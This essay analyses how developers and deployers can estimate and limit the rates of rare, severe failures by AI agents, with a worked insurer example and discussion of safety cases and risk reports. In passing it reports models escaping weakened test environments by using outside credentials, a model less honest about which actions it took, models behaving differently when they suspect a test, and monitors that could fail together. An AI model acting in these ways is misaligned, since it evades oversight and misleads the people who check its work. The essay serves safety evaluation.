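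Ecologists have a method for estimating how many animals they haven't seen, which could also be used to estimate how many incidents go undetected. Suppose a developer's monitor finds 50 incidents, outside researchers separately find 20, and 10 appear on both lists. The monitor has caught half of the incidents the outsiders found. If it catches half of all incidents, there are about 100, of which 60 are known. The estimate assumes the two searches are independent. If both tend to find the same conspicuous cases, the true number is higher than 100. The method also fails if the outsiders see only the records the developer has chosen to give them.

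A developer must then decide what to disclose, and the more thoroughly it looks for incidents, the more it has to disclose. California accuses OpenAI of revealing too little, but the state can also cite each incident OpenAI finds as evidence against the company. At Texas City, fear of the consequences discouraged workers from reporting incidents. Wijk and colleagues worried that their report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators. They acknowledged that this worry affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but stood by their conclusions.

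Companies that report incidents honestly would look less bad if they also published the number of runs. A company with 80 incidents in 10 million runs has a much lower rate than one with 27 in 100,000, but readers who see only the counts will think its rate is higher.

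## Deciding what to do when the act cannot be predicted

A company usually has to decide whether to deploy an AI agent before anyone has published a failure rate for ordinary use. Its test results leave a range of possible rates, from zero up to some bound. The decision should depend on that bound, how often the agent will act, and how much harm one failure would do.

### What a report on a severe act should state

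In an invented tester's report, an agent manages customer accounts for an insurer, and each run ends with one irreversible action. The worst thing the agent could plausibly do is permanently erase the wrong customer's records.

| Item | Entry in the report |
|---|---|
| Average | 98% of runs had no fault of any kind |
| Situations and samples | 3,000 different situations, one run of each, no wrongful erasure |
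| Upper bound | 1 in 1,000 irreversible actions |
| Worst prompt found | Two customers with the same name: in a separate search, the agent erased the wrong records in 30 of 200 runs |
| Forecast for expected use | Up to 10 wrongful erasures a month, at 10,000 irreversible actions a month |
| Assumptions | The situations resemble the insurer's own; the agent did not behave better because it recognised a test; the grader misses almost no erasures |

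The insurer could learn almost nothing about erasures from the average alone. The number of situations lets a reader check the bound, which could be as high as 3% if the tester had run 100 situations 30 times each. The worst prompt is useful because the insurer knows how many of its customers share a name, and the tester probably doesn't. If two customers with the same name come up once in every 1,000 actions, the agent will meet about ten such pairs a month and erase the wrong records for one or two of them.

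The developer should also state how many earlier versions failed the same test, and whether it has since trained the agent on those situations.

The true number may be zero, but an insurer that knows nothing else about the agent shouldn't count on a clean month. With the uniform prior used earlier, 3,000 clean runs give only a 23% chance that the next 10,000 actions will all be clean.

### A worked decision

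Suppose each wrongful erasure costs the insurer $100,000 and the agent saves it $30,000 a month. Ten erasures would cost $1 million, so the test results alone don't justify using the agent.

The insurer could add a second check, in which a separate program or a person reviews each irreversible action before it takes effect. If the check catches 99% of wrongful erasures, the expected number falls from ten a month to 0.1, at an expected cost of $10,000 a month, and the agent pays for itself. There is still a 70% chance of at least one wrongful erasure within a year. The check will also stop some harmless actions. If it stops 5% of them, somebody has to review about 500 a month, which takes about 42 hours at five minutes each.

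The figure of 0.1 is correct only if the check's misses are independent of the agent's failures. Suppose nine of the ten failures are ordinary slips, of which the check catches 99%, but the tenth comes from a situation that makes the check less reliable too, so that it catches only half of such cases. The expected number of missed failures is then 9 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.59 a month, which would cost $59,000, nearly twice what the agent saves.

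The insurer therefore needs to know how well the check catches this agent's own failures. To show with 95% confidence that the check catches at least 99% of them, the insurer would need to test it on about 300 failures and see it stop every one. The agent produced none in 3,000 ordinary runs, and the search produced 30. If the check stops all 30, the insurer can conclude only that it catches at least about 90% of failures involving customers who share a name.

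The insurer has other ways to bring the number down:

| What the insurer does | Erasures a month to allow for | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 10 | The test resembles real use |
| Adds the check | 0.1 | The check catches 99% of every kind of failure |
| Adds the check | 0.59 | The check misses half of one failure in ten |
| Extends the test to 300,000 clean runs | 0.1 | The tester can find enough different situations |
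| Makes all but 100 actions a month reversible | 0.1 | The remaining 100 are no riskier than the rest |

The last option could mean keeping deleted records for a month before destroying them. The insurer can do this without estimating how good the check is. Even if the agent failed on all 100 remaining actions, the insurer would lose 100 sets of records rather than 10,000.

If the insurer goes ahead with the check, it should count the erasures the check stops as well as the ones that get through. If there were no attempted erasures in the first month, adding that month to the 3,000 test runs would lower the bound from ten a month to about 2.3. The new bound would cover only failures the check can recognise.

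### Setting a threshold for the rate

The insurer could set a maximum failure rate in advance, as aircraft engineers do. The highest acceptable rate is the one at which expected losses equal the benefit:

benefit per month / (actions per month × cost of one failure).

With the figures above, this is 30,000/(10,000 × 100,000), or 3 in 100,000. The upper bound from the tests is 1 in 1,000, about 33 times too high. Closing the gap by testing alone would take 100,000 clean runs.

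*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, which makes sense only if somebody has decided what is unacceptable. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, criticises Anthropic for leaving this open. He calls its judgements about risk categories "a function of vibes" and asks what result would have led it to declare that a model had crossed its second threshold for biological weapons, though he agreed with the decision not to declare it. He worries that because each new model is only slightly better than the last, a company that judges each step by itself may never notice the step that matters. A number fixed in advance would guard against that, and other people could dispute it.

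The acceptable rate falls as the harm grows. If one failure cost the insurer $1 billion instead of $100,000, the acceptable rate would be 3 in a billion, and demonstrating it by testing would take a billion runs without a failure. For the most severe acts, then, it is practically impossible to verify that a system meets the threshold, even though the threshold is easy to calculate. Thezvi makes a related distinction in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. He would accept some expected damage from OpenAI's training runs if it stayed well within what OpenAI could pay, and OpenAI did pay, but he regards damage with no such limit as a very different situation.

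Developers set thresholds mostly for what a model can do, because they can measure that directly. On 1 December 2026, the Greek press reported a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, that companies should prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. They suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Developers can use such a threshold to decide when to demand more evidence about rare acts, but they still have to get that evidence some other way.

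### Limiting what one action can do

Someone who thinks the rate can't be known well enough may prefer to limit the damage any single action can do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) takes a similar approach. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment, meaning a model's tendency to act as people intend, so it restricts what models can access and do while it trains and tests them. The company now considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access. It also uses several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit harm.

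The main advantage of limits is that they apply even in situations nobody has tested and don't depend on the model behaving the same way in tests as in use.

The weak point is whatever enforces the limit. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on isolation alone. Adding layers helps to the extent that they fail separately, as with the insurer's second check, but several layers may depend on the same thing. For example, OpenAI explains that monitoring works best if a model writes down what it intends. If a new model stopped doing so, every safeguard that reads its reasoning would get worse at the same time.

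Limits on single actions can also miss harm that builds up. An agent allowed to delete only one record at a time can still delete thousands in an afternoon, so the total needs a limit too.

Limits also make agents less useful. Customers pay for agents that can send messages, change files and use the internet, and OpenAI says that alignment and controls on the whole system become more important as models gain broader access. Restrictions are therefore tightest in the laboratory and loosest in public use, where a rare act has the most chances to occur. Holding deleted records for a month costs the insurer little, but delaying a payment or an email may defeat its purpose, so for those actions the insurer again needs an estimate.

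A developer can also hold back a whole model. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment standards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay a precaution and said no incident had prompted it. A developer can delay training without estimating a failure rate, but without an estimate it is hard to say when the delay should end.

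### Relying on averages

Averages are still what developers can measure best, and they do affect decisions, such as OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests and was less honest about which actions it had taken. These results were enough to show that the new model was worse in ways users would notice, even without an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe.

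Averages also show progress. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's results from more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping a deliberately weakened test environment. Mythos 5 used files or credentials outside the environment in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The fall from 39% to 3.1% is far too large to be chance. Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3%, but its difference from Mythos 5.2 is about four scenarios, too small to show a buyer which is safer.

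The argument for averages is strongest when two models have similar abilities and do similar work, and it weakens when the newer model can do more damage. According to hugobowne's *Overview*, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, reports that the model did better than its predecessors on nearly every safety measure. Its rate of destructive actions was 0.8%, compared with 25% two generations earlier. Anthropic still judged that it posed the greatest alignment risk of any of its models, because its rare misaligned acts could have more severe consequences.

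Some arithmetic supports that judgement. The rate fell by a factor of about 31, so expected harm rises if the average damage per harmful act, multiplied by the amount of use, grows by more than that factor. This could plausibly happen when an agent that used to edit single files starts administering a company's servers.

Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and said this made its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Its better average may therefore partly reflect how it behaves when it suspects a test.

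A buyer choosing between two similar agents can use the averages. An insurer whose losses are limited and whose test is large enough can set a threshold. If one failure would be ruinous, the main protection has to be limits on what an action can do, because neither an average nor a feasible test can rule out a very rare failure.

### How developers describe rare severe acts

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from industries where accidents kill people. It suits rare acts because it can combine tests with evidence about permissions, monitoring and earlier models.

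In September 2026, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run for an advanced model. Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

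OpenAI's guidelines rely on procedures that don't require a known failure rate. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article by 卜, describes them in detail. A colleague looks for holes in the argument, independently estimates the risk, and writes a dissent that the training team must answer. Any senior reviewer, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can veto the run. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. This rule addresses failures like the one in June, when an alarm went off and the on-call staff let the run continue.

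The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's use by employees and customers. The guidelines also recommend blocking thresholds for how often a model recognises that it is being tested. A numerical threshold is sensible here because testers can measure how often a model mentions a test, though this misses any suspicions it doesn't put into words.

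Thezvi thought the list was good but incomplete. He wanted developers to count an attempt as an incident even when a safeguard stops it or the model abandons it. One reason to agree is that if safeguards stop 99% of attempts, counting only completed acts discards 99% of the evidence about how often the model tries.

Anthropic publishes a risk assessment every few months and states its conclusions in words. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of sabotage by its models as "very low but not negligible". In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in hacking tests. An upper bound also rises when the evidence gets weaker, even if the best estimate doesn't change. Anthropic kept the rating at "low" for Opus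 5.5 in September and for Mythos 5.2 in November.

To support its rating, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) separates known misalignment from misalignment Anthropic may have missed, and misalignment that appears everywhere from misalignment that depends on context. A model that behaves well except in a rare situation corresponds to the context-dependent kind. Anthropic rates the expected harm from severe unknown cases of this kind as low, but lists as a limitation that they may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. The report also assesses irreversible threats separately from reversible ones, as the insurer did.

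*making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, a reader's account on LessWrong, explains that the risk from each kind of misalignment is the product of three probabilities. For known misalignment, the first is high, because Anthropic has observed examples, and the other two are low. If each low probability is between 1% and 10%, their product is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The calculation must also use the chance that safeguards fail when the model attempts harm, which may be much higher than their ordinary failure rate.

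A risk rating in words doesn't suggest precision that the evidence lacks, and outsiders can still disagree with it. METR questioned the method of Anthropic's risk report but agreed that the risk was low, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. However, a rating in words doesn't show what would follow if it changed. When Anthropic raised its rating in August, Axios reported that the company did not plan to release a more powerful internal model but was not slowing development broadly. Readers could not tell whether a rating of "moderate" would have led to a different decision.

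Outside assessors may put numbers on some of these claims. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo Research will examine four claims about OpenAI's models, including that they have not tried to subvert their developers' intentions during internal use. If Apollo searched a million tasks with a detector that catches 80% of such attempts and found none, the rate of attempts would probably be at most about 4 per million tasks, assuming the tasks were independent. A developer could include that figure in a safety case, next to the number of tasks it expects the model to perform.
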